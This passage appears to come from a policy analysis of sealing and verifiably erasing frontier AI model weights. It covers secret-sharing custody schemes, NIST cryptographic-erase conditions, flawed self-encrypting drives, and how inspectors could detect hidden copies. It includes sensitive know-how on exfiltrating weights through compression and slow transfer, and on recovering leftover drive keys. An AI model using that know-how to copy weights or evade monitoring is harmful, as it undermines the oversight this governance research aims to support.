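Shamir saw that a suitable choice of k and n lets a minority block the majority. If b holders refuse to cooperate, n − b shares remain. The others can unseal the model only if n − b is at least k. A blocking set, meaning a group large enough to prevent unsealing, therefore needs at least n − k + 1 holders. That is three in a 3-of-5 scheme and two in a 9-of-10 scheme.

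The same group can erase the model for good. If n − k + 1 holders destroy their shares, only k − 1 remain, and k − 1 shares fit every possible key equally well. No computer, however fast, can recover the key from them. A smaller group can't block or erase, because the remaining holders still have the k shares they need.

A holder that refuses to use its key share can change its mind, but one that destroys the share cannot, and the other side may be unable to tell which has happened. It is difficult to prove that no copy of a share survives, so a holder could pretend to destroy its share and use it later.

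The number of holders needed to unseal and the number needed to block add up to n + 1, so for a given n, making a seal harder to open also makes it easier to erase. Shamir recommended schemes in which n = 2k − 1, such as 3-of-5, because the key survives the loss of nearly half the shares. Erasing then takes as many holders as opening. This suits a company that never wants to lose its signing key better than it suits states that want a credible way to get rid of a model.

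### The neutral holder and the nested split

A tempting compromise is a 2-of-3 scheme in which the United States, China and a neutral country each hold one share. If a fire destroyed one share, the other two would be enough to recover the key, and the neutral country could help settle disputes.

A two-of-three split fails between rivals because any two shares can unseal the model. The United States and the neutral country could unseal an American model without China's consent, and China and the neutral country could do the same with a Chinese one. Each rival would have to trust the neutral country for decades, through changes of government, bribes and threats. Neither rival could erase a model by destroying its own share, because the other two shares would still unseal it. Compared with a simple two-way split, this scheme protects against accidents, but each rival loses its veto and its power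 to erase the model.

The parties can instead get that protection within each country by nesting the scheme. The data key is the sum of an American half and a Chinese half, and each country splits its half among five of its officials, any three of whom can recover it.

Suppose the American half of the key is 7 and the Chinese half is 12, with all arithmetic done modulo 17. The data key is their sum, 19, which is 2 modulo 17. The Americans choose the curve 7 + 3x + x² and give their five officials its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 11, 0, 8, 1 and 13. The first three officials can recover the American half, which is the curve's value at zero, by taking three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives 33 − 0 + 8 = 41, which is 7 modulo 17. China does the same with a curve whose value at zero is 12. Even if all five Americans pool their shares, they learn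 only the 7, and the data key could still be any of the 17 possible values, depending on the Chinese half.

Unsealing the model requires three officials from each country. Three officials from one country can block it or erase the model. Each country can lose two key shares without harm, but if either loses a third, both permanently lose access to the model.

A 6-of-10 scheme with five holders on each side also takes six people, but it is much weaker because five Americans and one bribed Chinese official could open the seal. Of the 210 possible groups of six, 110 have fewer than three members from one of the countries. An 8-of-10 scheme guarantees at least three people from each side, since neither side has more than five. However, it fails if any three shares are lost, whereas the nested scheme can survive four losses if each side loses two.

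| Scheme | Fewest holders who can unseal | Fewest who can block or erase | Can one rival unseal without the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2, one share per rival | 2 | 1 | No |
| 2-of-3 with a neutral country | 2 | 2 | Yes, with the neutral country |
| 6-of-10, five holders per rival | 6 | 5 | Yes, with one defector |
| 8-of-10, five holders per rival | 8 | 3 | Only with three defectors |
| Nested, 3-of-5 within each rival | 6 | 3 from the same side | Only with three defectors |

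Shamir described another way to give holders unequal power, by handing some of them several shares. In his example, a company president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and any three shares are enough to sign a cheque. The same method can safely include neutral countries. The United States and China could hold three shares each and two neutral countries one each, with seven shares required to unseal the model. Unsealing would then take both rivals and at least one neutral country, because the rivals together hold six shares and one rival with both neutral countries holds only five. The model could still be unsealed after one of the eight shares was lost, but losing a second would make it unrecoverable. A nested scheme can tolerate more losses by adding a third part to the key and splitting that part among the neutral countries.

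Third countries have their own reason to want part of the key. A seal that only the United States and China control protects each from the other, but it doesn't stop them from agreeing to unseal everything. If a council of 15 states held a third part of the key under a 10-of-15 split, the two rivals would also need ten of its members to unseal the model. But any six members could erase the model by destroying their shares, which the rivals might find hard to accept.

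The nested scheme might also solve the problem of the untrusted machine. An American machine could encrypt the weights under the American key, and a Chinese machine could then encrypt the result under the Chinese key. Neither machine would have the other's key. To unseal the weights, China would remove its layer first, and the United States would then remove the inner one. At two gigabytes per second, adding the second layer would take a little over eight minutes. The Chinese machine used for the tests and the hash would still have to read the weights, so the parties would need to keep it separate from the Chinese machine that encrypts them. The rehearsal would also have to confirm that both layers can be removed.

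### Three things the parties could split

So far the parties have split the data key itself, which is the simplest choice. The shares are small and the only cipher is AES-256. The best known general quantum attack would need about 2^128 steps to find the key, which is far out of reach. But a person or machine has to put the whole key together at each unsealing, and every new model needs a new key and a new set of shares.

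The parties could instead wrap the data key, meaning that they encrypt it under a public key and split the private key needed to decrypt it. The holders could generate the private key jointly, once, and never assemble it. A sealing machine would need only the public key, so the developer could seal further models without calling all the holders together. If several models share one private key, destroying its shares erases all of them, so the parties should use a separate key pair for any model they might want to erase alone.

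Common public-key systems, such as RSA, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. An attacker could copy the encrypted weights, the wrapped key and the public key today, then decrypt the weights once such a computer exists. This is worse than an ordinary leak because it also undoes erasure. Even if every holder had honestly destroyed its share, the computer could work out the private key from the public one. Brandão and Peralta write that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption by 2035, except in hybrid systems that add a quantum-resistant method and stay secure if either method holds. States that hope to seal models for decades should use a quantum-resistant system or a hybrid from the start. The quantum-resistant systems are newer, and cryptographers have had less time to attack them.

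A third option avoids ciphers by splitting the weights. The machine generates a terabyte of random bits, called a pad, and XORs it with the weights. If four bits of the weights are 1011 and the pad has 0110, the result is 1101. One country keeps the pad and the other keeps the result. XORing the two pieces gives back the weights. Each piece alone is random noise, consistent with every possible file of that length, so no future mathematical discovery or quantum computer can recover the weights from it. Destroying either piece erases the model.

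The total is two terabytes instead of one, which is cheap to store. Handling the pieces is the bigger burden, because each side must keep a terabyte free of errors for decades and must destroy drives to get rid of it. If each country also split its piece 3-of-5, each of the five shares would be as large as the piece, for a total of ten terabytes across both countries.

The pad must also be truly random and used only once. If a program stretches a short seed into a terabyte of pad, the seed is in effect a key and the scheme depends on a cipher again. A hardware noise source running at 100 megabytes per second would generate the pad in just under three hours. If the developer reused the pad for a second model, anyone with both masked files could XOR them and cancel the pad. XOR also provides no integrity check, so the delegations would need to record hashes of both pieces.

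For most agreements, splitting the data key in a nested scheme seems the best choice. AES-256 is probably one of the least likely parts of the arrangement to fail, and small key shares are far easier to guard and destroy than drives holding a pad. A pad makes sense for states that fear an unknown weakness in AES more than mishandled drives.

### Where NIST's threshold project stands

NIST has not yet standardized the more advanced of these techniques. It has published on threshold schemes since 2019 and released its first call for them on 20 January 2026. NIST is asking research teams for specifications, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. Each team must first present a preview of its plans.

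By October NIST had posted 60 previews from three rounds, and several cover parts of the sealing protocol. MPC MINIons and Symphony propose ways to run AES with a split key, and PiVer proposes a method of verifiable sharing. Amber, Adamas and THQC propose quantum-resistant decryption with a split private key, and TORTL proposes joint key generation.

These are plans, and the full submissions are still to come. The call set an intended deadline of 19 October 2026 for complete packages, but NIST later said it would confirm the dates only after the third round of talks, which ended on 13 October. NIST expects to publish an initial report around 2027 that would describe the submissions and might recommend further work, so a standard is probably years away.

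Running AES with a split key would be attractive for sealing because no machine would ever hold the data key. But the holders' computers would have to exchange data for every 16-byte block, and a terabyte has 62.5 billion blocks. States that wanted to seal a model this year could instead encrypt it with ordinary AES-256 on one machine, split the key with Shamir's 1979 scheme, and then destroy the machine.

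## Cryptographic erase on storage drives and the NIST rule on earlier plaintext

Burning computers is an expensive way to get rid of data, and a company that retires thousands of storage drives needs something cheaper. Many drives accept a command, called cryptographic erase, that replaces one key inside the drive and makes everything stored on it read as noise. It applies Boneh and Lipton's idea for backup tapes in the drive's hardware. NIST has written conditions for when an owner may rely on it. The first is that all the data was encrypted before it was stored, and existing AI models generally don't meet it.

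### One key inside the drive

A self-encrypting drive has an encryption circuit in its controller, the small processor between the computer and the storage medium. The controller holds a random key, called the media key, and uses it to encrypt files as the computer writes them and decrypt them as the computer reads them. The owner cannot switch this off, so the drive has encrypted its main storage area since the first write. Chandramouli and Hibbard note in the July 2025 draft of their NIST guideline that some drives leave small areas unencrypted, such as the one holding the program that asks for a password at start-up.

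A new drive decrypts its contents for anyone who plugs it in. The owner locks it by setting a password, and a well-designed drive then encrypts the media key under a second key that depends on the password.

To erase the drive, the owner sends a command and the controller overwrites the media key with a new one. If the drive stored a file's bits 1011 as 1101 under the old key, it might read those stored bits as 1110 under the new one. The controller can instead leave the media key in place and destroy the second key that encrypts it.

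Cryptographic erase typically takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the drive. A 20-terabyte hard drive that writes 250 megabytes per second would need about 22 hours to overwrite all its data once.

Overwriting is also unreliable on solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory. Flash cells wear out after a limited number of writes, so the controller spreads writes across them, which is called wear levelling. When a computer overwrites a file, the controller usually puts the new version in different cells and marks the old ones as unused, but the old data stays there until the drive reuses the space. Drives also have spare capacity that users can't reach directly. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can address 900. The other 124 gigabytes could hold about an eighth of a one-terabyte model. Cryptographic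 erase covers those cells too, because the controller encrypted whatever it stored there.

A developer that keeps its weights in cloud storage can't reach the physical drives, so cryptographic erase may be its only option. Some drives use separate keys for separate partitions, which would let an owner erase one model and keep another. The draft recommends erasing the whole drive where possible, since data can end up outside its partition, for example when the drive moves the contents of a failing block.

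### NIST's conditions

NIST published the final version of Chandramouli and Hibbard's guideline on 26 September 2025, replacing the 2014 edition, and withdrew the July draft the same day. According to the announcement, the final version gathers the guidance on cryptographic erase into its own section, widens the types of keys an owner may erase, and clarifies when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable. The conditions below use the draft's wording.

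The draft sorts ways of removing data into three categories. "Clear" defeats somebody who plugs in the drive and uses ordinary recovery tools. "Purge" and "destroy" both defeat a well-equipped laboratory, but purging may leave the drive reusable, while destroying ruins it. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that a nation-state has such a laboratory, so clearing would not be enough for weights that a rival government wants. Cryptographic erase counts as a purge technique if the owner meets the conditions.

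The draft rules it out for purging a drive in two cases:

- Somebody turned on encryption after sensitive data had already gone onto the drive, without sanitizing the drive first.
- Nobody knows whether that happened.

Turning on encryption protects data the drive writes from then on, but plaintext written earlier may remain in spare or unused cells. Destroying the key does not erase that plaintext.

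An owner can consider cryptographic erase if all the data, including virtual copies, went onto the drive encrypted. The owner must also know where the drive stores the key, be able to sanitize that location, and sanitize every copy of the key. If other keys wrap the data's key, the owner must be able to sanitize them too. The drive's erase commands must be clear enough for the owner to identify and use.

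The draft also warns about keys that have been backed up or placed in escrow (left with another party for safekeeping), because a key that survives outside the drive could decrypt the data later. In those cases, the owner should not trust cryptographic erase unless highly confident about how and where the outside keys were kept. According to BitRaser, which sells erasure software, the final guideline restricts the method to drives whose sensitive data is all encrypted and warns that the method may be unsuitable if the keys have been backed up, escrowed or stored externally.

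Under the draft, the effort needed to read erased data equals the strength of the key or the cipher, whichever is weaker. If a drive uses 256-bit AES keys but its faulty random-number generator can produce only 2^40 of them, a machine testing a billion keys per second could try them all in under 20 minutes.

If the parties to an AI agreement wrapped the data key under a public key, that wrapping would also need to be strong. RSA with 2,048-bit numbers, still a common choice, has a strength of about 112 bits, below the 128-bit minimum that BitRaser reports for the final guideline. Connolly, who writes for another erasure company, reports in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* that the final version also adds a caution about quantum computers for data that will stay sensitive for a long time, which might include weights sealed for decades.

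NIST wrote the guideline for American civilian agencies. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve, and it has no force in China. An AI agreement would have to state the conditions in its own text.

### Which conditions over-threshold weights fail

Developers generally train and run models on plaintext weights, so by the time an agreement requires encryption, plaintext copies have usually passed through training clusters, backups and the servers that answer users. Encrypting the weights at that point would fall under the first case in which the draft forbids cryptographic erase, where sensitive data was stored before encryption was turned on.

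NIST's conditions apply to one drive at a time. If the sealing machine writes only ciphertext to a new drive, that drive meets the conditions because it has never held plaintext. The developer's older drives don't meet them just because a sealed copy exists somewhere else. An agreement covers the model wherever it has been stored, so every drive that ever held the weights must meet the conditions or be destroyed.

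| NIST condition | Drives used before sealing | New drive with only the sealed file |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption came before the sensitive data | Fails, except on drives that encrypted from the first write | Passes |
| The owner knows what the drive held before | The developer may know, but the rival doesn't | Passes if both sides saw the drive unpacked |
| All the data went onto the drive encrypted | Fails, with the same exception | Passes for this drive only |
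| The owner can find and erase every copy of the key | Depends on the drive maker | Each side can vouch only for its own shares |
| No backup or escrow, or high confidence about it | Depends on the developer's records | Fails by default, because splitting a key is escrow |

The exception in the table could save a lot of work. If a developer used self-encrypting drives throughout its data centres, it could purge each one with a command, provided the drives met the other conditions. This would not help with files copied elsewhere, because a self-encrypting drive returns plaintext whenever an authorised computer reads it.

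The condition about earlier contents is harder for rivals to check than for a company wiping its own laptops. A company that has used the same drives since they were new can look up what they held. A rival government has only the developer's records, which the developer could have edited, and cannot know about drives that were never recorded.

Split custody falls under NIST's escrow warning by default, because its purpose is to put pieces of the key in other people's hands. NIST makes an exception for an owner who is confident about where the keys went. That exception fits a two-way split fairly well, because each state needs to be certain only about its own half.

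That certainty depends on no one having copied a card. In the nested split, three of China's five officials can erase the Chinese half by burning their cards, but not if one of them had earlier photographed a card as a backup in case of fire.

A bigger problem is that the sealing machine held the complete data key during the ceremony. A copy taken there would be the kind of outside key that the draft warns about, and neither state could make it useless by destroying shares.

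### Disposing of the sealing machine

The sealing machine fails the same conditions as the developer's old drives, because the weights arrive on it in readable form. The draft also warns that encryption software often stores its keys in the file system or elsewhere on the drive. It advises combining cryptographic erase with another method unless the owner is confident that every copy of the key has been protected and destroyed. This is another reason for the two delegations to destroy both the machine and the drive that brought the weights into the room, instead of wiping them.

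The draft advises against shredding or pulverizing storage media for anything above the lowest security categories, because data is now stored so densely. According to Connolly, the final guideline gives the same advice. Shredding is riskier for keys than for weights, because a fragment of a shredded terabyte might hold only a useless scrap of the model, while a 32-byte key is small enough to survive whole on one fragment. Demagnetizing has no reliable effect on flash memory, and the final version, as Connolly quotes it, no longer accepts it as a way to destroy a drive. The draft's other options for destroying media are burning, melting and breaking the material down completely, for example in acid.

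Key shares on paper must also be destroyed, since the draft allows no other method for paper. If an official's share is in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally, the device can overwrite the share on command. The parties would then have to trust the device's maker.

### Drives that left their keys behind

In 2019 the Dutch computer scientists Meijer and van Gastel reported critical weaknesses in the encryption of many solid-state drives, which in theory should have been at least as good as encryption software. Their paper, *Self-Encrypting Deception*, covered internal drives and external USB models made between 2014 and 2018 by three manufacturers. These were Crucial, Samsung and SanDisk, according to the Open University of the Netherlands' *Bernard van Gastel presented paper at the IEEE Symposium*. Buyers have to trust the manufacturer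 because they can't see how a drive handles its keys, so Meijer and van Gastel reverse engineered the firmware, the software that runs on the drive's controller.

According to the summary of *Self-encrypting deception*, Meijer's 2018 conference talk on the Samsung and Crucial drives, an attacker could recover all the data on many models "without knowledge of any secret". The media key on those drives therefore did not depend on the owner's password. In a sound design, the password is used to unlock the media key, so the drive itself can't decrypt anything without it. In a bad design, the controller can decrypt the data without the password and only checks it first, so an attacker who changes the firmware to skip the check gets the data.

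A drive with that flaw could still erase its data properly, as long as it destroyed the media key. The flaw that matters more for erasure comes from wear levelling, as the researchers explained in a passage quoted in TechSpot's *Hardware-based disk encryption can be bypassed in certain SSDs*:

1. The drive stores the media key unprotected.
2. The owner sets a password, and the controller replaces the key with an encrypted version.
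3. Wear levelling puts the new version in a different part of the chip and marks the old location as unused.
4. Until the drive reuses that location, an attacker can still retrieve the unprotected key.

The same could happen with an erase command. If the controller writes the new media key to fresh cells and leaves the old key in place, the drive reports success and its contents look like noise. But a laboratory that reads the chip directly could recover the old key and decrypt everything. To erase a key in flash, the controller has to clear the whole block of cells that held it and any earlier blocks that held a copy.

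Crucial released new firmware for all its affected drives, and Samsung did so for its T3 and T5 portable models. For its EVO drives, Samsung recommended encryption software instead, TechSpot reported. In 2019 Seagate told CERT/CC, a clearing house for security flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, that its certified self-encrypting drives were not affected. In September 2019 Microsoft changed BitLocker, the encryption program in Windows, to encrypt new drives in software by default. Previously, BitLocker had relied on a drive's own encryption if the drive offered it.

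The drives in the study are now at least eight years old, and the results don't show that current models have the same flaws. But owners had bought those drives for their encryption and had no practical way to tell that it was broken.

### What an inspector can learn from an erased drive

An inspector can't confirm a cryptographic erase by examining the drive, because the encrypted data is still there. The drive returns noise after a proper erase, but also if the controller has switched to a new key and left the old one somewhere on the chip. The draft therefore bases assurance on what the owner knows about the drive and its keys.

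Much of that knowledge has to come from the manufacturer. The draft lists ten things for a buyer to find out before relying on cryptographic erase, including how the drive generates its keys, which areas it leaves unencrypted, and whether any key has ever been copied out of the drive or loaded into it. Another is what happened to the earlier copy of the media key when the owner first set a password, which is the situation Meijer and van Gastel described.

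A sample vendor statement in the draft describes a fictional Acme drive. When the drive finds a defect in a location where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite the location, continues, and reports success if the rest of the operation worked. An office manager might accept that, but a government checking that a rival's model has been erased should want the drive to report a failure so that it can be incinerated.

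Chandramouli and Hibbard concede that it may be "difficult or impossible for users to know for sure" how a drive carries out an erase command. Federal agencies deal with this partly by requiring encryption modules that have passed government validation. Rivals have no shared validation programme, and each might suspect the other's laboratories of certifying a back door. Both countries' laboratories could take apart sample drives, as the Dutch researchers did, using drives from the same production batch. The rivals could then agree to use only that model and firmware version.

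NIST's sample certificate of sanitization would be a useful starting point. It records the drive's maker, model and serial number, the sanitization method and tool, and who checked the result. The parties to an AI agreement would need to add the drive's history, including when it first held weights, which machines it was connected to, and where its keys had been. A claim that a model has been erased can be no more reliable than that history, and much of it may not exist for models trained before the agreement.

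For a model that has not been trained yet, inspectors could start the record before the permitted training run begins. They could list every drive in the cluster, confirm that each one encrypts from the first write, and log each key as the drive creates it. If the parties later decided to seal or erase the model, the listed drives would meet NIST's first condition. The list would not cover weights in the processors' working memory or files sent out of the building.

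## Copies of the weights made before encryption

During training, a cluster's working memory can hold a hundred readable copies of a model. No single chip has room for a frontier model, so the developer spreads the weights over a group of chips and runs many groups in parallel. Each group processes different text, and the groups regularly combine their updates so that their weights stay the same. Barnett describes both this method and saving numerous checkpoints during the run as standard practice. A one-terabyte model takes at least 13 H100s for the weights alone. Training takes several times more, because the chips also have to hold intermediate results. If each group had 100 chips, a cluster of 10,000 would contain 100 copies.

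During training, the software regularly saves the weights to storage as checkpoints, because chips fail often in a large cluster and the developer would otherwise have to start again. Unlike copies in memory, checkpoints survive a loss of power. Developers keep some old checkpoints in case training goes wrong later, and they may keep backups in a second building.

After the main run, different teams fine-tune the model by training it a little further on selected examples. One version might answer customers' questions and another might write code, while others never leave the company. Engineers also compress the weights by storing each one in fewer bits. Developers commonly run models at two or even four times compression, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). The developer then copies the release version to every group of servers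 that answers users, and some of those servers belong to other companies. Amazon and Google, for example, both offer Anthropic's Claude models through their own clouds.

Researchers and customers sometimes receive the weights too, and copies can leak from them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. Both companies found out because the copies were posted publicly, which a spy would not have done.

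The counts below are invented to give a sense of scale for a one-terabyte model that took 100 days to train and then went on sale.

| Where the readable copies are | Copies | Do they survive a power cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the training chips | 100 | No |
| Checkpoints, one kept per day | 100 | Yes |
| Backups of those checkpoints | 100 | Yes |
| Drives of the developer's own inference servers | 300 | Yes |
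| Drives of inference servers in partners' clouds | 200 | Yes |
| Compressed and fine-tuned versions | 50 | Yes |
| Stolen or leaked copies | Unknown | Yes |

That makes 750 copies on drives, not counting any stolen ones. The early checkpoints hold a half-trained model that would not be worth hiding, but one from the last week of training could be almost as good as the finished model. A sealing ceremony encrypts only one file, and the hash recorded there would not match any fine-tuned or compressed version.

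### How little it takes to keep a copy

A terabyte takes about 2.2 hours to send over a one-gigabit line and 13 minutes over a ten-gigabit line, which is ordinary inside a data centre. Shops sell fingernail-sized memory cards that hold a terabyte.

Compression can shrink a copy further, but only by about a third if the copy has to be exact. A common format uses 16 bits for each weight, eight of which record its rough magnitude. Nikulin (2026) notes in *Unweight*, a technical report from the internet company Cloudflare, that in trained language models those eight bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information, while the other eight barely compress. Exact compression could therefore cut 16 bits to about 10.6, and a terabyte to about 660 gigabytes.

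A thief doesn't need an exact copy. Brown and colleagues compressed models much harder, then repaired the resulting errors with a short period of further training. They cut a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they call 16 times compression, although the arithmetic gives about 14. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The further training used a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text in the original training. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would get, so the model's abilities must have come from the compressed weights.

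A model with 7 billion weights did worse after compression. At 1.52 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and even at three bits it lost five points. This model got only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain some of the difference. The paper also reports 160 times compression for a model with 70 billion weights, but that figure is based on how much the compressed weights differed from the originals. Brown and colleagues did not have the resources to fully test what that model could still do.

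All of these ratios are relative to 16-bit weights. Kimi K3 already uses about four bits per weight, so reducing that to 1.15 bits would shrink it by a factor of 3.5, from 1.56 terabytes to around 450 gigabytes, if the method worked on a model that large.

Brown and colleagues consider an outsider who has broken into a server and must send the weights out slowly to avoid notice. They estimate that compression could cut the transfer from months to days. At the detection rate they assume, 0.1% a day, defenders would catch a 100-day transfer about one time in ten and a four-day transfer about one time in 250. Compression helps much less if a developer wants to hide its own model, because an employee, unlike the outsider, can walk into the building and copy the weights to a USB drive.

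One proposed defence is a forensic watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training in tests, but those tests didn't include attempts to remove it. The watermark would help inspectors trace a stray copy they had already found, but it wouldn't help them find one. A developer setting a copy aside could also leave the watermark out.

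### The developer is the hardest party to check

Barnett calls verifiable deletion unsolved, partly because normal training scatters copies of the weights over many chips and drives. He argues that even if tamper-proof logs covered the entire training run, somebody might extract the weights through a side channel, meaning physical traces of a computation such as a chip's power use or radio emissions.

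Barnett expects a developer to find extracting the weights much easier than an outsider would, even from hardware designed to prevent it. An outside spy would have to get equipment next to the chips, but the developer owns the building they are in. The developer also wrote the training software, knows which of thousands of files to copy, and keeps the records that inspectors would ask for.

Most work on securing weights assumes that the company wants to keep them from leaking. Under an AI agreement, the rival mainly worries that the company or its government has kept a copy on purpose. Better data-centre security doesn't help much if the party under suspicion controls it.

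Barnett concludes that once a developer has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at a minimum monitor what that developer runs and keep watching for weights leaving its systems. Encrypting one copy of the weights would not remove the need for this monitoring.

His argument is about what a state could prove, and he does not estimate how often developers would hide copies. Most employees of most companies would presumably obey the law. His argument also leaves room for evidence short of proof, which inspectors in other arms agreements usually work with. The useful question is how far such evidence could lower the chance of a hidden copy.

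### Encrypting earlier and watching the exits

One remedy is for the training software to encrypt every checkpoint, starting with the first, before writing it to a drive. Destroying one key would then erase the checkpoints and their backups together, and the drives would meet NIST's first condition.

Encrypting checkpoints during training leaves some gaps. A cluster needs the key every time it restarts from a checkpoint, so the key would be used regularly for months on machines the developer controls. The weights would also still be readable in the chips' memory. Some processors can run programs in memory that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, but Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

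The bigger problem is that encryption from the first write does nothing for models that developers have already trained. After an agreement takes effect, new runs above the threshold would be illegal, so encryption would mostly cover smaller, permitted runs. It would do the most good for models trained between now and an agreement. A government that thinks it might someday want to seal or erase those models could require encryption without waiting for a treaty. This would take little computing power, since ordinary processors encrypt gigabytes per second.

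Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach for models already in use, which is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely. In its summary of their report, MIRI suggests that monitoring every copy of a deployed AI may be feasible if developers can secure the weights in a small number of data centres. A cap on outgoing data would help. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about 93 days to leave. A thief who could compress it 14-fold would need less than a week, so the cap would have to be very tight or somebody would have to inspect the traffic. A cap would also have no effect on copies that left before it was imposed.

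Routine checking can also create copies. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post on auditing a data centre's calculations, proposes that the operator send everything needed to repeat a calculation, potentially including the model weights, to a secure room inside the data centre. The operator's audit computer and the verifier's computer would each get a copy, so the weights could end up on two more machines, even if the room is well guarded.

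### Logs, inspectors and informants

Logs are more useful for detecting training than for detecting copying. In the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a secret training run. This works because training takes many chip-hours. Copying a terabyte takes hardly any chip time, and a server can do it while every chip is busy with declared work.

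Records of storage and network traffic would be more relevant. Inspectors could compare the number of drives a company bought with the number it can show them, or ask its internet provider whether a terabyte left the building on a given night. But much of this information may be gone for a model finished two years ago. Cloud companies also move many terabytes every night for legitimate reasons.

Physical inspection has long been used in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear material, runs about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal the material, and making more of it takes a large plant. An inspector looking for model weights, however, would have to consider every drive in the country. The owner could also encrypt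 the hidden copy under a private key, and the inspector could not then tell it from any other encrypted backup.

A search thorough enough to find any remaining copies of the weights would expose other secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the access needed to check compliance can also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit. A government that let Chinese or American inspectors read the drives in its military data centres would reveal far more than whether it had kept a copy of one model.

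Inspectors may find it easier to learn about hidden copies from staff than by searching drives. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are likely to be effective, partly because other industries have used them successfully. How well they work depends on how many people know about a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 2% chance each year of telling an inspector. If ten people know, the chance that at least one tells an inspector within ten years is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If only two know, it is about 33%.

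One person can keep a copy of the weights, but using it takes more people to supply the chips, run the model and act on the results. A government that stores its copy as insurance can limit the secret to a handful of officials. Interviews are therefore more likely to expose a copy in use than one in storage.

### What a better seal is worth

The chance that a readable copy exists somewhere affects how much effort the parties should put into the seal. Suppose that chance is 20%, and the chance that the seal fails, for example because somebody steals enough key shares, is 1%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (0.80 × 0.99), or 20.8%. Cutting the seal's failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the total only to 1 − (0.80 × 0.999), or 20.08%.

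A tenfold improvement in the seal therefore lowers the total risk by 0.72 of a percentage point. Lowering the chance of a hidden copy from 20% to 19.3% would have the same effect. Even with a perfect seal, the total risk would be 20%. The two failures may be linked, because a state willing to hide a copy might also be willing to steal key shares. That would make the total slightly lower than 20.8%, but not below 20%.

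Honest mistakes alone could produce the 20% figure. In the invented example there were 750 copies on drives. If each had a 1-in-3,400 chance of being missed in the clean-up, because a backup was mislabelled or somebody took a drive home, the chance that at least one survived would be about 20%.

A search that finds nothing lowers the estimated chance that a hidden copy of the weights exists. Suppose that chance was 20% before the search, and that several years of interviews, inspections and rewards for informants would expose a hidden copy half the time. That means a 10% chance of a copy that the search would miss and an 80% chance of no copy. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a copy falls to 10 out of 90, or about 11%. With a search that would expose nine hidden copies in ten, a clean result lowers it to 2 out of 82, or about 2.4%.

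| Chance of a hidden copy | Total risk if the seal fails 1% of the time | Total risk if the seal fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no search) | 20.8% | 20.08% |
| 11% (search catches half) | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| 2.4% (search catches nine in ten) | 3.4% | 2.5% |

The better seal removes about a quarter of the total risk in the bottom row and hardly any in the top row. It makes sense to build an adequate seal, put most of the remaining effort into finding copies, and improve the seal later if the search goes well. But nobody knows how well such a search would work. A nine-in-ten detection rate seems optimistic for a file that fits on a memory card, and a rival that distrusts the searchers would not accept the figure anyway.

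How much doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley's example is the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the parties needed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. AI negotiators could similarly agree to seal the declared copies and leave undeclared ones out of the agreement.

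### Smallpox in two freezers

Governments have already spent decades deciding whether to destroy a dangerous virus that two rival powers hold. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the official stocks of variola, the virus that causes it, ended up in two laboratories, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk in Russia. The stocks are sequestered, but control over them is not split. Each laboratory has its own live virus, and neither country can stop the other from using its stock except through WHO's rules and politics.

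The plan was to destroy both stocks at the same time on 31 December 1993, according to Watanabe's *Poxvirus Research Advances May Stay Stock Destruction*, but the date passed with the virus still in storage. WHO's member states recommended destruction again in 1996. In 1999 they allowed the laboratories to keep the virus temporarily for medical research, in case of bioterrorism, and in 2002 they extended the delay, according to CIDRAP's *WHO smallpox vaccine reserve gains support*. In 2011 they reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed and agreed that they needed to set a date, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

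Each time the scientists met one research goal, they had another. In July 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. Two months later, most members of WHO's advisory committee said that vaccine developers no longer needed live virus beyond the studies already approved, but most also said that drug developers still did. WHO notes that the committee wanted a second drug that works in a different way. WHO reported in 2025 that Russian regulators had approved another drug by late 2024 and that the committee still recommended developing more.

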